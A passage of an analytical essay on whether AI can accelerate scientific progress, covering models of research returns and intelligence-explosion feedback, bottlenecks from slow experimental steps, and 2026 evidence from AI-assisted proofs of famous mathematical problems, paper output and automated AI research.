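These forecasts are compatible with Rescher's law of logarithmic returns, so they do not require progress to be exponential. Suppose that total research effort grew by 4 percent a year, continuously compounded, and produced linear progress. Over a century, the total would rise about 55-fold. Making the same progress in a decade would require the same 55-fold rise in ten years, an increase of about 49 percent each year.

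That figure applies to accumulated effort. Annual effort has to grow faster, because the whole increase must come from ten years of work. After a long period of 4 percent annual growth, accumulated effort equals 25 years of work at the current rate. To raise it 55-fold, researchers would have to add about 1,340 years' worth of current effort within a decade. Annual effort would have to almost double every year, ending about 900 times as large as it is now.

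This is close to the growth of around 100 percent a year that MacAskill and Moorhouse say is necessary. By the same calculation, their conservative ten-million-fold rise would produce about 310 years of progress, which also matches their estimate. This assumes no duplicated work (λ = 1). If λ is 1/2, the result is still about 220 years, because duplicated work also slowed progress during the century used for comparison.

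Someone who thinks twentieth-century progress was linear can therefore accept the forecast. To reject it, they would have to doubt that AI research effort will grow as fast as the forecast assumes, or that it can replace human effort.

### What a single jump would buy

AI might instead raise research effort only once. The table shows what would happen under logarithmic returns if AI raised effort tenfold overnight. Progress is in years at the old pace, and pace is a multiple of the old pace.

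| Years after the jump | Progress if effort then grows 4 percent a year | Pace at that time | Progress if effort then stays flat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.6 | 7.4 | 8.4 |
| 5 | 29 | 3.8 | 27 |
| 10 | 44 | 2.5 | 40 |
| 20 | 65 | 1.7 | 55 |
| 50 | 104 | 1.1 | 76 |
| 100 | 157 | 1.0 | 93 |

If effort goes back to growing at 4 percent a year, the jump eventually puts science about 58 years ahead of where it would have been. Science gains more than half of that lead in the first decade. The pace then falls back towards the old one, even though ten times as many researchers, human and artificial, are at work.

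If effort stays flat after the jump, progress drops below the old pace after about 22 years. After a century, science has progressed less than it would have without AI, because steady growth of 4 percent a year would by then have multiplied effort 55-fold. This could happen if AI replaced human researchers and companies then ran short of money or electricity for more computers. Cunningham and colleagues take that possibility seriously, noting that local opposition stopped at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

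### When progress adds to effort

So far, effort has grown for reasons unrelated to progress. AI could change that, since better AI software does more research with the same computers. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows how to put this into the idea production function. Let *A* be the efficiency of AI software and *C* the computing power devoted to research. If AI does all the work, research effort is *C* times *A*. The equation becomes:

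dA/dt = θ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

Dividing by *A* gives a percentage growth rate of θ C^λ A^(λ−β). If computing power stays constant, this rate rises when the ratio λ/β, which economists call the return to research effort, is above 1, and falls when it is below 1. If the ratio equals 1, growth stays exponential.

The next table applies this test to published estimates. Each row shows what would happen if research effort rose in proportion to the thing being improved, with λ set to 1.

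| What improves | β | λ/β | Time each doubling would take |
|---|---|---|---|
| American total factor productivity | 3.4 | 0.29 | 5.3 times as long as the one before |
| AI software, low estimate | 0.83 | 1.2 | 11 percent less than the one before |
| AI software, high estimate | 0.53 | 1.9 | 28 percent less than the one before |
| Chip density | 0.2 | 5 | 43 percent less than the one before |

The American figure comes from Bloom and colleagues' data. The other pairs of exponents that fit those data give ratios between 0.25 and 0.28, also far below 1. A feedback loop through technology in general would therefore fade quickly. If productivity started out growing at 1.5 percent a year, it would take about 119 years to double and then more than 600 years to double again.

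Chips easily pass the test, but their doubling time did not keep shrinking. Denser chips helped engineers design the next ones but did not replace the engineers, so research effort did not rise in proportion to density. A low β leads to self-sustaining acceleration only if the technology can also do the research.

The difference between the AI rows and the American row leads to a mixed forecast. AI software could improve faster and faster through a feedback loop that the rest of science lacks. Other fields would speed up only for as long as AI kept increasing the research effort going into them.

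When λ exceeds β, AI efficiency reaches infinity at a finite date in the equation. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this literally, and he shows that it is harder to achieve than the equation implies. The equation leaves out generation time, the time one AI system takes to produce the next. If every generation takes three months, there are only four a year, and finite improvements per generation cannot add up to infinity in a finite time. For efficiency to reach infinity, generation times would have to shrink towards zero.

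Ord also finds that growth can be faster than exponential without reaching infinity in finite time. If *dA/dt* is *A* times the logarithm of *A*, then *A* grows double exponentially, as Kurzweil claimed computing does. Nobody knows which equation AI research would follow. The model also treats better AI as cheaper AI, so it leaves out discoveries that more intelligent systems might make but that any number of cheaper ones would miss.

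### Why Chollet's AI stalls

Chollet reached the opposite conclusion in 2012. In his model, an AI researches AI and uses each discovery to make itself faster, but each discovery has less impact than the last by a fixed factor. He found that the AI's rate of progress would fall towards zero.

This result follows from Chollet's assumption about impact, which leaves only a fixed amount of progress available. Suppose the discoveries add 50 points, then 25, then 12.5, and so on. However many the AI makes, they never add up to more than 100. The AI's speed depends on that total, so it soon levels off. Each new discovery still adds half as much as the last, so progress stalls.

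A different assumption removes the stall. In the field Chollet simulated to justify his model, total impact grows roughly with the square root of total effort for the first seventeen researchers. If an AI's speed rises in proportion to its total impact, the gain in speed would then cancel the falling impact of each further unit of effort, and the AI would make steady linear progress until it ran out of valuable discoveries. If the impact of each further unit fell more slowly, the AI would accelerate.

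Chollet concedes that growth could look exponential at first if there were enough big discoveries to make. He also says that an AI with exponentially growing resources could make linear progress, or faster progress if its resources grew fast enough. His disagreement with forecasters of an intelligence explosion is therefore partly about how far away the limit is. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that there is a limit but think it is distant. They say that, on some measures, language models need roughly 100,000 times as much computation to learn as a human brain uses by adulthood. That comparison is very rough, but a limit 100,000 times above today's efficiency would leave room for about 17 doublings.

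### Whether AI research passes the test

The estimates for AI software in the table come from work by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill on three areas of AI research. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) use these estimates in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* to argue that governments should prepare for such an explosion. The paper's co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic.

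They calculate that if AI did all AI research, the return to effort stayed between 1.2 and 1.9, and nothing else got in the way, AI progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half. A year of progress at today's pace would then take five weeks. They stress that the estimates rest on limited data and simplified models. If the true return were slightly below 1, progress would slow instead of accelerating, and the low estimate of 1.2 is not far above 1.

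Cunningham and colleagues ask whether acceleration has already become self-sustaining while people still do part of the work. They measure AI ability with Epoch's Capabilities Index. Judging from past models, a roughly 2.7-fold increase in algorithmic efficiency raises the index by 6.5 points. They also assume that research effort and efficiency have both been tripling each year, so that a given percentage increase in effort eventually produces the same percentage increase in efficiency. For acceleration to sustain itself without more people or computers, those 6.5 points must therefore raise research effort about 2.7-fold, or roughly 15 percent per point.

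They then estimate the actual effect. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. Anthropic's engineers have reported that AI makes them about four times as productive. Over 16 points, that is a gain of about 9 percent per point, well short of 15 percent. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' figure is very likely too high, which would make the shortfall larger.

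However, a higher estimate of algorithmic progress would reverse this result. Cunningham and colleagues list another estimate in which algorithmic efficiency improves tenfold a year instead of threefold. With that change alone, the threshold falls to about 7 percent, and the 9 percent gain would exceed it. If AI only doubles productivity, which is the top of the range in a METR survey of technical workers, the gain is about 4 percent per point, below both thresholds. Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill, two of the economists involved, call the calibration "very loose" in a note for METR and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

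Chan and colleagues also judge that AI research has not yet reached the threshold, but they think newer systems are probably getting close. An average over 16 points may not show this, because each point could be worth more as AI takes over more of the work.

Cunningham and colleagues separate automation from acceleration. In their models, AI could do all AI research and progress could still fade, if each improvement made the next one hard enough. The mathematician I. J. Good, by contrast, argued in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" cause an intelligence explosion. In May 2026, Clark estimated a 60 percent chance that an AI system could build its own successor by the end of 2028, which is a forecast of automation, not acceleration. In a METR study from August 2025, the typical expert gave a 20 percent chance that growth in effective computing power,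 which counts better algorithms as extra computers, would triple by 2029. The typical superforecaster, a person with an unusually good record of predictions, gave 8 percent.

### The steps that stay slow

All these calculations assume that AI can speed up every part of research. Suppose a project takes 100 days and a tenth of the work has to stay at human speed. If AI does the other 90 days of work ten times as fast, the project takes 19 days. If AI does that work instantly, the project still takes 10 days, so the speed-up can never exceed tenfold. The table gives the results for other shares of work that stay at human speed.

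| Share of work that stays at human speed | Speed-up if AI does the rest 10 times as fast | If 100 times as fast | If instantly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |
| 5% | 6.9 | 17 | 20 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 20% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |

Making a century of progress in a decade requires a tenfold speed-up. If a fifth of research has to stay at human speed, that much progress takes at least twenty years, however many AI researchers there are.

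MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment by raising the necessary growth in effort from about 1,000-fold to 10,000-fold. This works only if more thinking can replace the slow steps. They suggest that AI could spend the equivalent of millions of years of human work on designing the most useful experiment, reanalyse old data, or run simulations instead, and that people and robots could do more experiments in parallel. These methods may considerably shorten a search for new materials, but they do less to shorten a trial that has to follow patients for five years.

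They also argue that overall progress depends on the average field, not the slowest. If half of all fields went 20 times as fast and the other half did not speed up at all, the average speed-up would be 10.5, just enough for a century of progress in a decade. But if every advance needed work from both halves in turn, the speed-up would be only 1.9. Progress in mathematics and computer science probably does count on its own to some extent. However, a "century of progress" in which medicine did not speed up would be very different from the twentieth century, and from what Amodei predicted in 2024.

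Even AI research has slow steps. In 2024, experiments took about 90 percent of the computing power that OpenAI spent on research and development, according to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite. A million AI researchers would have to share the computers available for experiments. Chan and colleagues say that if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest models, the limited data suggest that software alone can't cause an explosion. It might if researchers can learn enough from small experiments, but nobody outside the companies has the data to tell whether they can.

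Better algorithms may also need bigger computers. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that algorithms have improved by about 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. They illustrate this with an extreme case in which an improved algorithm adds nothing until the company has enough computing power to exploit it. In that case, even if AI invented years' worth of better algorithms in a month, models would improve only as fast as companies could build data centres.

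Large training runs can take three months or more, which limits how short Ord's generation time can get unless developers keep improving an existing model instead of training a new one. Data could also run short. Text on the internet is growing too slowly to sustain even the current pace beyond 2028, according to research that Chan and colleagues cite. AI systems can generate their own practice problems in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers, but biology depends more on slow, expensive real-world tests.

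A partial loop can therefore start fast and then stop, a pattern Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. Suppose that training a model involves two processes that each use half the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI reduces that process's computing needs to zero, training still requires half as much computing power as before. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking results takes few resources, such as making existing models run faster, and least with new designs that researchers can judge only by training a large model.

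### What the three views predict

If progress is exponential in the way Kurzweil describes, a century of progress in a decade would fit the existing trend. If the pace doubles every ten years from 2000, the 2030s would see about 115 years of progress at the 2000 pace. AI would be the latest in his series of techniques, and the acceleration would continue after it.

In Romer's growth model, by contrast, β is 0, so a tenfold rise in effort would make the percentage growth rate of knowledge ten times as high for as long as the extra effort lasted. If research effort also grew with knowledge, any λ above 0 would cause an explosion. But the steep fall in research productivity since the 1930s is strong evidence against a β of 0 for science as a whole.

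Under Rescher's law, the linear view predicts that progress will speed up while effort grows faster, then return to its old pace. In a field where β is exactly 1, progress is linear for a different reason, and a tenfold rise in effort would permanently raise the yearly gain up to tenfold.

The implications of stagnation for AI forecasts depend on its cause. If useful discoveries are running out, AI will mainly help researchers make the remaining ones sooner. For example, if each doubling of total effort adds 20 percent less progress than the one before, all future doublings together would add only about 78 years of progress at today's pace, no matter how much AI adds to the effort. If the slowdown instead comes from researchers needing longer training or from badly run institutions, this limit doesn't apply, though AI would help more with training than with institutions.

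The last table compares these views after effort jumps tenfold and then stays flat, with λ at 1. The figures show the pace of progress relative to the pace before the jump. In the exponential column, pace is measured as percentage growth. The stagnation column uses the 20 percent decline from the example above.

| Years after the jump | Exponential (Romer's model) | Linear (Rescher's law) | Stagnation (discoveries running out) |
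|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 7.1 | 6.4 |
| 5 | 10 | 3.3 | 2.3 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| 20 | 10 | 1.1 | 0.5 |

All three views predict a large acceleration within the first year, and ordinary measurement errors could easily hide the differences between them. An early burst of AI-assisted discoveries would therefore not refute the linear view, or even the view that discoveries are running out. Evidence that can distinguish the views comes five to ten years later, and only if somebody has recorded how much effort went into the research.

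### Observations that could separate them

Speed alone is also a poor guide to whether AI progress has become self-sustaining. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) compares the strength of the feedback from AI's contribution to its own improvement with the rate at which further progress gets harder, much as epidemiologists ask whether each infected person infects more than one other. This feedback can pass the critical level before anyone notices an acceleration. Progress can also be rapid while feedback is below that level, for instance because companies keep buying more computers.

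A better sign would be AI efficiency doubling in less and less time while the number of people and computers working on it stayed the same. If each doubling took longer than the last, β would be larger than λ, even if the first few were impressive. Companies are unlikely to freeze their budgets for a test, so economists will probably have to subtract the effect of growing inputs. Cunningham and colleagues say this requires figures on how companies divide research spending between staff, experiments and running AI models. They found no public data on the spending on running models.

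Evidence from outside AI also matters. If progress sped up in mathematics and software but drug development continued at its old pace for a decade, slow steps such as trials would be the likely reason. If trials got faster and drug companies still found few better treatments, a shortage of discoveries would be a more plausible explanation.

The compute bottleneck is easier to test, because an AI company could randomly give some teams more AI researchers and others more computing power, then compare their results. Since that would be expensive, Cunningham and colleagues also suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

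## Whether AI has raised the rate of discovery so far

AI's clearest effect on discovery has been in mathematics. In 2026, AI systems settled questions that people had worked on for decades, and mathematicians or proof-checking programs have confirmed several of the answers. In most other subjects, the available studies count papers or code, so they measure volume more than importance.

In July 2025 several AI models solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. The problems had known answers, so solving them was not a discovery. But according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), mathematicians who had dismissed such models as too error-prone then began to experiment with them.

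### New proofs and forgotten ones

Many of the early attempts used problems posed by Paul Erdős, which the mathematician Thomas Bloom (not the economist Nicholas Bloom) had been collecting on a website since 2023. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* counts 565 solved problems on the site and 652 open ones. Some "open" problems had answers in forgotten papers, so an AI system could clear a problem from the list without proving anything new.

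On Christmas morning 2025, Kevin Barreto announced that he and Liam Price had used GPT-5.2 to solve Erdős Problem 333. A few hours later, someone pointed out that Erdős had resolved it in 1977. By 4 January the pair had a solution to Problem 728, and this time nobody could find an earlier proof.

That month a team led by Google DeepMind reported running its Gemini model on 700 problems listed as open. The team solved four and found existing solutions to nine more. In May a second DeepMind team reported that its best agent had solved 9 of 353 open problems, for a few hundred dollars per problem. If that was the cost of each attempt, each solution cost about 39 times as much, or roughly $10,000.

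In Epoch AI's FrontierMath Erdős test, GPT-6 Astra solved two of 68 open problems on a fixed budget, or 3 percent, about the same share as the DeepMind agent solved in May. The two results are weak evidence about whether models improved in between, because the problems and budgets differed and some of the easier problems had probably already been solved in earlier attempts.

The list was also shrinking before AI contributed much. Between January 2024 and August 2025, Thomas Bloom's site changed 111 problems from open to solved, between five and six a month, though some of those solutions were old too. The AI solutions are real mathematics, but most of the problems were minor, and the totals can't show how much faster the important ones are being solved.

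### The famous problems

The first important result came on 20 May 2026. In 1946 Erdős had conjectured a limit on how often the same distance can occur among a given number of points on a plane, and mathematicians generally believed him. An internal OpenAI model found a counterexample using algebraic number theory, a distant subject that nobody had successfully applied to the problem. Timothy Gowers wrote that he would have recommended the paper to a leading journal "without any hesitation".

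People improved the result within weeks. Four mathematicians, including Thomas Bloom, then used related techniques to disprove a version of another old conjecture, about sums and products of numbers. This later work is better evidence of the result's importance than the problem's fame, because it shows that other researchers learned something they could use.

Later results concerned the Millennium Prize Problems, seven questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute has offered $1 million each since 2000. Only one, the Poincaré conjecture, had a recognised solution before 2026. The table shows the status of the main claims in late November.

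| Claim | Date in 2026 | State of checking | Human understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Navier–Stokes equations for fluids can break down if an outside force acts (OpenAI) | 8 September | A computer has checked the proof | Very limited |
| Quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis (OpenAI) | 6 October | Number theorists have worked through it | Good |
| Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use for three of the four fundamental forces, has a sound mathematical basis (OpenAI) | 26 October | A computer has checked the proof, and five physicists have checked that it addresses the right problem | Limited, with the written proof unpublished |
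| The Navier–Stokes equations can break down without an outside force (Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge) | 20 November | Incomplete, because a data file is missing | Too early to tell |
| Riemann hypothesis, about how prime numbers are distributed (Alpöge, with Claude) | 20 November | Several independent programs have checked the proof | Very limited |

The computer checks use Lean, a programming language in which a small program tests whether each step of a proof follows from earlier ones. This test doesn't show whether the code states the intended theorem, so someone has to check that separately. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how volunteers did this. They put the accepted statement of the hypothesis in a separate file and used two tools to confirm that Alpöge's code proves exactly that statement. They then ran the proof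 through checkers written by different people in different languages, and declared "full confidence" in it.

Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released 17 million lines of code but no conventional paper. Three months earlier, an unreleased version of Claude had failed to prove the hypothesis. According to Anthropic, that attempt still raised the proven minimum share of the relevant points that obey the hypothesis from 41.6 to 67.2 percent.

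The historical half-life implies that an open conjecture has about a 0.6 percent chance of being resolved each year. At that rate, the chance of settling two of the six remaining Millennium problems in one year would be about 1 in 2,000. The Riemann proof and the first Navier–Stokes proof would make two. Clay has said that the Navier–Stokes problem has "apparently been settled", but it considers a solution for the prize only after two years in print, according to Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*.

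People might have solved both problems soon anyway. Mathematicians expected Navier–Stokes to be the next Millennium problem solved, and Buckmaster and Alpöge were already close to an answer, although they were using AI too. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, another proof of the Riemann hypothesis became public, by Alessandro Masullo, an independent mathematician who had worked on it for almost 12 years without AI. His 900-page draft is unfinished, but Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?* quotes a news report in which his former adviser, Brian Conrad, called it credible and without major gaps. If Masullo's proof is correct, AI brought the answer forward by much less than the decades many people had expected.

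Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* reports that Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. Superforecasters had given only a 10 percent chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of the year. So many results in six months are hard to explain as coincidence. AI has very probably raised the rate at which mathematicians settle famous problems, but nobody can yet say by how much.

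Part of the increase came from the amount of research effort. OpenAI ran about 10,000 AI agents for 88 hours on Navier–Stokes, the equivalent of one agent running continuously for a century. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) estimates the computing cost at $6 million to $10 million. The Yang–Mills proof builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. In Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, Edward Witten, who helped write the official statement of that problem, says that with "ten Balabans" mathematicians would have finished by the 1990s. On his account, a difficult programme lacked people to carry it out, and AI supplied the labour.

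### 722 manuscripts

On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an internal model, announcing them in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. The company had given the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant. The manuscripts fall into 372 families. One family can contain a main result, its consequences and alternative proofs, so the number of manuscripts overstates the number of discoveries. Most results took about as much computing power as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, OpenAI's premium service.

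Many of the manuscripts come with Lean proofs, and OpenAI accepts that some of those without them may contain faults, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* says that the mathematicians who advised on the release confirmed the breakthroughs, but International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* says that they have not endorsed them.

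OpenAI also says that a single agent produced nearly every paper from a single prompt. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, told Scientific American that people should treat such claims as unverified until others can use the model and repeat the results. His objection concerns how few resources and how little help the model needs, and a correct proof would still be correct if the model had more help than OpenAI says.

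The quasi-Riemann hypothesis is the result that mathematicians have studied most closely. The Riemann hypothesis says that certain points where the zeta function equals zero all have a real part of 1/2. OpenAI's model proved that none of them has a real part above 7/8. Maksym Radziwiłł, whose techniques the proof uses, said that most consequences of the full hypothesis already follow from this, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026). The proof combined familiar concepts, although experts had expected it to need new ones. Alpöge's proof superseded the result six weeks later, but people can follow the earlier argument and may be able to reuse it.

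In another case, AI constructed an object that an influential 1996 paper had said could not exist. "Maybe we all would have died not knowing the answer," a mathematician named Engel told Quanta Magazine. Results like these are discoveries. But the total of 722 mainly measures output until mathematicians have read and checked more of the other manuscripts.

### What an unread proof is worth

If importance means how much people learn, a proof that nobody understands may add little. The value of the answer alone depends on the problem. Many published theorems assume the Riemann hypothesis, so a correct proof would establish all of them, even if nobody read it. Mathematicians had hoped that work on Navier–Stokes would give them new tools for studying turbulence, and to get those tools they need to understand the argument.

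So far, AI-generated proofs mostly haven't taught mathematicians much. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University told NPR that OpenAI's 166-page paper "doesn't teach us much", though he thinks it could after serious rewriting. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge then found that the Lean proof doesn't match the written one. Hansen thinks the Lean version does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. Readers of the paper may therefore be studying an argument that no computer has checked.

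Physicists already trusted Yang–Mills theory because its predictions match experiments so well. Witten calls the proof "a very important milestone" for mathematics but doubts that it will change how physicists work. The proof leaves out the second half of the prize problem. Witten thinks that half could explain how quarks bind together, but that it is probably still far from being solved.

AI may therefore be moving the slow step from finding proofs to understanding them. Thomas Bloom describes amateurs posting AI-written papers of 100 to 200 pages that no person has read or will read. Noga Alon, a Princeton mathematician who has solved dozens of Erdős problems, has stopped working on them because he sees no point now that AI can solve them. If fewer experts work on such problems, fewer may be able to explain the answers. AI could help with explanations too, but so far there is much better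 evidence that it helps people find answers faster than that it helps them understand those answers faster.

### More papers

Fields outside mathematics have no equivalent of Lean to check whether a finding is right, so researchers mostly measure how much scientists publish. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (Castellacci, Ciarli and colleagues, 2026) reviews this work. It cites a 2025 analysis by Kusumegi and colleagues of 2.1 million preprints, papers that authors post before peer review. The analysis linked the use of language models to increases in output per researcher of 23.7 to 89.3 percent, depending on the field and the author's background.

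The increases were largest in the social sciences and humanities and among researchers whose first language isn't English. AI therefore seems to help a lot with writing, which benefits people who have good results but struggle to describe them in English. It doesn't follow that they find more results.

Kusumegi and colleagues also found that complex writing used to be a sign of a better paper, but that this relationship reversed with language models. Journals received manuscripts that were more elaborate but had less substance, so editors can no longer rely on polished prose as a sign of careful work. Another audit cited by Castellacci and colleagues examined 2.5 million medical papers and found one fabricated reference for every 277 papers in early 2026, compared with one for every 2,828 in 2023.

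Kapoor and Narayanan, who see AI as a normal technology, point out that the number of papers multiplied over the past century while measures of breakthroughs levelled off. They call this the "production-progress gap" and doubt that a shortage of papers is holding science back. They expect AI to widen the gap by speeding up production without removing the real bottlenecks.

More papers could even slow progress if scientists have limited time to read. Suppose a field publishes 100 papers a month, ten of them valuable, and its experts have time to read all 100. They will find all ten. If AI doubles the number of papers to 200 and raises the number of valuable ones to 14, experts who read 100 at random will find only seven valuable papers on average.

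This example assumes readers can't pick out the good papers. AI could help by making a large literature easier to search, and it could also ease the burden of knowledge, one of Kapoor and Narayanan's bottlenecks. The mathematical results also directly contradict any claim that AI can raise only production, though in mathematics machines can reject wrong answers before anyone reads them.

The largest study in the review, by Hao and colleagues, contains evidence both for and against an acceleration of science. Across 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences, researchers who used AI published about three times as many papers as others and received nearly five times as many citations. But the range of topics that scientists studied collectively shrank by 4.63 percent, and their engagement with one another's work fell by 22 percent. Productive scientists may have been more likely to adopt AI,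 so the threefold difference probably overstates AI's effect. The narrowing of topics is fairly small, and scientists might still discover more while studying a narrower range of topics. Castellacci and colleagues conclude that the gains to individual researchers are well established but that acceleration of science as a whole is not.

### Code and AI research

Software shows a similar gap between activity and finished work. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent. If both figures described the same programmers, they would fit a simple model in which writing code is a little over a third of the work behind a release and AI does not speed up the rest.

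AI research should benefit early, because its researchers work mostly in code and build the tools themselves. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude had led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. Anthropic's own models made the ratings, and people still supervised the work. Even if that 26 percent took no time, research and development as a whole would go only about 35 percent faster unless the remaining work also sped up.

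That fits Anthropic's finding that its pace of progress had not doubled in a sustained way. But METR estimated in October that capabilities had recently been growing about twice as fast as before. Both can be right if the increase is too recent to count as sustained, or if the true figure is near the bottom of METR's plausible range. Either way, automation has risen much faster than the measured pace of progress.

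In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 agents research questions from two unpublished projects to work on without human guidance. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results. Two cases can't establish a success rate, but they suggest that current agents are better at carrying out experiments than at producing findings that experts accept.

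### How long a breakthrough lasts

Even if AI has sped up AI research, new ideas may not keep coming. In *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026) studied this question using 7.2 million computer science papers from 1990 to 2025. They treated each noun in the papers' abstracts as an idea. They counted an idea as active once it appeared in at least ten papers in each of two consecutive years, and as dead after three years below that level.

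They then followed the number of active ideas after two breakthroughs: AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition model that began the deep-learning era, and the Transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models. Each time, the number grew along an S-curve to a higher ceiling than before, then fell below it, modestly after AlexNet and severely after the Transformer. Since large language models spread in 2022, the curve has already begun to bend downwards, before reaching the new ceiling.

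Lu and colleagues blame concentration, in which researchers crowd into the winning approach and abandon the varied work that might produce the next breakthrough. Inequality of attention among topics, on a scale from 0 to 1, was steady for decades and then rose from 0.26 to 0.33 in the eight years after 2017. In 73,089 peer reviews, reviewers' average confidence in their own judgement fell from 3.9 to 2.9 out of 5, which may mean that fewer papers reach reviewers who know the subject.

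Counting nouns is a crude way to measure ideas, however. A word can disappear because researchers rename a method or take it for granted, even if they still use it. The most recent figures are the least reliable, because an idea counts only if it is still in use a year later, and the records end in December 2025. Lu and colleagues say the period since 2022 is too short for a definitive claim. Their evidence of exhaustion after the Transformer is stronger, but researchers developed large language models from the Transformer during the same years, so a shrinking vocabulary evidently did not prevent another breakthrough.
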